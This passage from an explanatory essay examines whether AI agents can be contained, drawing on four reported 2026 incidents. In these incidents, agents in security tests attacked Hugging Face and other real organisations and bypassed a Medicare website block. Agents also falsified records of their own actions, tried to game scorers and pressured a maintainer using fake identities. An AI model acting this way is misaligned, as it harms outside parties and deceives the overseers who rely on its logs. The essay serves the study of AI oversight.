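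Some forms of containment don't require predicting what a program will do. A computer in a locked room with no network connection can't attack a website, whatever program it runs. Alfonseca and colleagues accept that complete isolation is an option but say it would mean giving up the AI's benefits. They also cite Bostrom's warning that even a narrow channel of communication carries some risk.

The theorem also applies to ordinary computers. Alfonseca and colleagues note that people run billions of programs without any formal proof of safety, and that phones have not started a nuclear war. They doubt that this "practical safety" would extend to a superintelligence, but they acknowledge that computability theory can't settle the matter. The theorem rules out only a guarantee of zero risk. The size of the risk depends on the system and the people who run it, and the incidents of 2026 provide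 some evidence about both.

### Four incidents in 2026

All four incidents involved agents, which are AI models that work on a task over many steps using tools such as a web browser. They happened during tests in which the models lacked some of the safeguards in the versions customers use.

The largest was the attack on Hugging Face in July. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents to measure how well its models could exploit security flaws, in an environment it had meant to cut off from the internet. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, found that about 1,200 of them exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, though they should have been isolated from one another, and that about 700 joined the attack. According to OpenAI, the agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers, obtained credentials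 and a limited amount of internal data, and downloaded four private code repositories.

Some of the tasks were impossible by mistake. Agents with these tasks looked for ways to trick the automatic scorer, and Wijk and colleagues think the attack was mainly an attempt to find out how the scorer worked. The agents also tried to falsify the records of their own actions, which people who supervise agents rely on. About 7 per cent of the transcripts the investigators evaluated contained small falsifications. At least one agent, quoted in the LessWrong version of the report, judged the attack malicious and took no part. OpenAI attributes the incident to a rare combination of impossible tasks, models that persist for a long time, and messages that led other agents astray.

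For the independent investigation, two METR researchers and one from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI. The company chose the dates they could examine and could remove non-public information from their report. They state that OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions, except where they note it in the report. They also had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable.

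OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to review 141,006 of its own test runs. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that in six of these runs, its Claude models broke into the systems of three real organisations. The models had to find a hidden piece of data on a fictional company's network, and their instructions said that they had no internet access. They had access because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the firm that provided the test environment. In the most serious case, a model obtained credentials and access to a database with several hundred rows of real data. In another, a model published malicious software that ran on 15 real computers. Anthropic found no evidence that any model was pursuing a goal of its own.

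The *Incident Report* (2026) from AISI, the British testing body, describes 122 runs with seven models, in which agents had to break into simulated networks. AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access. In 10 runs, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations. The worst sequence began when an agent tried to insert malicious code into a public software project. The agent then created several false identities and used them to press one of the project's maintainers to accept the code. The maintainer refused, and AISI found no resulting harm.

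| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 (Anthropic) | 43 | 9 | 17 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | 35 | 1 | 2 |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0 |

These runs were not fully independent, because some agents found and used material that an earlier one had left behind. AISI gives several causes: agents that kept searching for a way through, very hard tasks, open internet access, no live monitoring, and no instruction to leave outsiders alone. Some agents also faced tasks with errors that made them look impossible, but others went too far even though they had everything they needed.

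In the fourth case, an OpenAI agent on an internal test was researching medical spending in Australia. A public website for statistics from Medicare, the national health insurance programme, blocked its access to some information. According to Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*, the agent got around the block and obtained aggregate statistics and internal file names that were not public. OpenAI found no sign that it had reached patient records, and the deputy prime minister called the impact "relatively minor". OpenAI said its models took unintended actions while looking up answers, which describes what happened more than why. The website was also outdated.

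The four cases differ in how quickly anyone noticed. The table combines the operators' accounts with The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*, Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) and Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026).

| Target | When it happened | When the operator found out | Had the target noticed? |
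|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | 11–13 July | 20 July | Yes, but not who was responsible |
| Three organisations (Anthropic) | April or later | 24 July | Two had not; Anthropic had not reached the third |
| Public software project (AISI) | 25–28 July | 28 July | Yes, the maintainer refused the code |
| Medicare statistics website | 19 June | By 12 August | No |

The operators could still stop their systems once they noticed what was happening. AISI ended all the runs within an hour of the alert. OpenAI ended the test on 20 July and reported that by 23 July it had shut down the family of models behind most of the attack, although it found one more version running on 29 July. The operators were worse at noticing in time than at stopping the systems. A late discovery would be much more serious if a model had copied its own weights to an outside computer, which Anthropic reports none of its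 models did.

### Why people connect systems they could isolate

A model without any connections can answer questions, but it can't search the web, repair a customer's software or book a flight. Customers will pay more for an agent that can do these things, so developers have a reason to connect their systems and may lose customers to competitors if they refuse. The software company that doubled its output with AI could do so only because it let the tools work on its code. By this argument, the owners of a powerful system will end its isolation themselves, so nobody has to break through it.

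Three of the four incidents partly support this, because people had accepted an outside connection that made the system more useful. OpenAI writes that its controls "balanced security and utility", because some tasks needed web browsing or additional software. AISI wanted its agents to be able to download tools, and wanted the test to show what a capable human attacker could do. It had judged this risk acceptable for earlier models and did not reconsider quickly enough as the models improved. The agent in the Medicare case needed the web because its task was to look things up.

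In Anthropic's case, by contrast, a misconfiguration gave the models internet access without Anthropic or Irregular knowing. Nobody had decided that the access was worth the risk, so the case provides little evidence about whether people weaken isolation to make AI systems more useful.

Even the other three cases are better evidence about usefulness than about competition. AISI opened the connection even though it is a government body with no product to sell. The published investigations don't show that OpenAI relaxed its controls to keep up with a rival. On 5 July, OpenAI shut down an internal service that its agents had taken over. It resumed the security tests two days later, and the attack on Hugging Face began on 11 July. Resuming so soon looks like haste, but OpenAI doesn't explain the decision, and a company without competitors might have done the same.

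Competition may matter more because most of the known damage fell on outsiders, such as Hugging Face and the organisations that Anthropic's models broke into. A developer that counts only its own losses will spend too little on isolation, just as each laboratory in Gan's model counts only its own share of the danger. If isolation also slows its research, a close rival gives it another reason to spend less on safeguards.

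The qualities that make agents useful can also make them harder to confine. OpenAI says persistence is valuable but can amplify misaligned behaviour. A customer wants an agent to keep trying when a program doesn't work, but this is dangerous when the task is impossible and the only ways left to score are forbidden. Schneier (2026), in *More Incidents of AIs Going Rogue in Cybersecurity Challenges*, calls such conduct "genie behavior". Genies in stories often grant a wish in a way the wisher never wanted.

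OpenAI's response to the attack shows that a company can isolate its research systems if it is determined enough, but OpenAI did so only as an emergency measure. It first blocked all outgoing network access from those systems, then allowed work to resume case by case under stricter controls.

### Growing capability or careless work?

Some researchers conclude from these incidents that confinement fails as models become more capable. Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) reports the view that better security controls alone won't prevent similar incidents. OpenAI's agents found previously unknown security flaws, so a list of known flaws would not have stopped them. At AISI, a set-up that testers commonly used for earlier models was no longer safe with newer ones. AISI adds that in several cases the margin between failure and success was narrow and depended on human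 vigilance, not on a technical barrier.

Others attribute such incidents to ordinary mistakes that people can correct. Anthropic describes its three incidents as closer to an operational failure than to a failure of the models' training. Its models got into real companies' systems by basic means, such as guessing weak passwords, and a correct network configuration would have kept them out. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI missed or failed to act on several warnings. On 27 June, for example, a monitoring tool raised an alert, but the on-call staff advised that the test did not need to stop.

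Ordinary safeguards might also have helped. OpenAI found that a model's tendency to attack infrastructure can fall more than 100-fold when it runs with the instructions and controls used in ChatGPT. But the company measured this itself, after the event, and even a 100-fold reduction may not be enough when agents work together. As a rough illustration, it would reduce 700 attackers to seven, and a single agent started the message board where most of the others were recruited.

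The behavior of Anthropic's models offers evidence for both sides. The oldest, Opus 4.7, continued its attack after identifying the target as real in its written reasoning. Mythos 5 came close to the same conclusion but then reasoned that it was still in a simulation. The newest, an internal test model, stopped when it found evidence that the target was real. Better models may therefore be easier to confine in one respect, because they are more likely to respect a limit they could cross. But Anthropic warns against concluding much from three uncontrolled cases, and Mythos 5, one of the most capable models, accounted for most of the unsanctioned actions at AISI.

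The disagreement is partly about whether failures share a cause that someone can remove. Anthropic's six bad runs amount to about one in 23,500. If each run failed independently at that rate, a developer would have a 98.6 per cent chance of at least one break-in per 100,000 runs. To keep the chance below 1 per cent over a billion runs, it would need a failure rate of one in 100 billion. But four of the six runs involved a fictional company that happened to share its name with a real website, and all six depended on the same misunderstanding about internet access, so correcting that misunderstanding would have prevented them all.

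The explanation of carelessness therefore fits Anthropic's case well but OpenAI's only in part. An earlier response by OpenAI might have prevented the attack, but the agents could still have found unknown flaws. In September another OpenAI model reached the internet, although the company had been strengthening its research systems since July. What counts as careless also changes as models improve. Developers can correct each weakness they find, but they have to look again with every more capable model, and a company in a hurry may put that off.

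The known incidents can't show how often confinement fails, because nobody issues a report when an agent stays within its limits. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* notes that METR has documented 44 cases in which agents acted against their users' intentions, broke out of test environments or faked results. That count doesn't give a failure rate without the total number of runs. Anthropic's review gives a total, but only for runs in which a model could have reached the internet, so its rate doesn't apply to AI use in general.

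Some failures also go uncounted. OpenAI found the Medicare incident only about eight weeks later, when it searched records of billions of test and training runs. Each disclosure prompted further searches, so the cluster of reports between July and September partly reflects how hard people were looking. The law firm Lowenstein Sandler cautions in *What Anthropic's July 30 Evaluation Review Adds for Organizations Deploying AI Agents* that two disclosures in nine days don't establish an industry pattern. METR wants companies to track such incidents systematically and to let independent researchers lead or review investigations of the worst ones. To estimate how reliable confinement is, those researchers would also need to examine a random sample of the runs in which nobody had noticed anything wrong.
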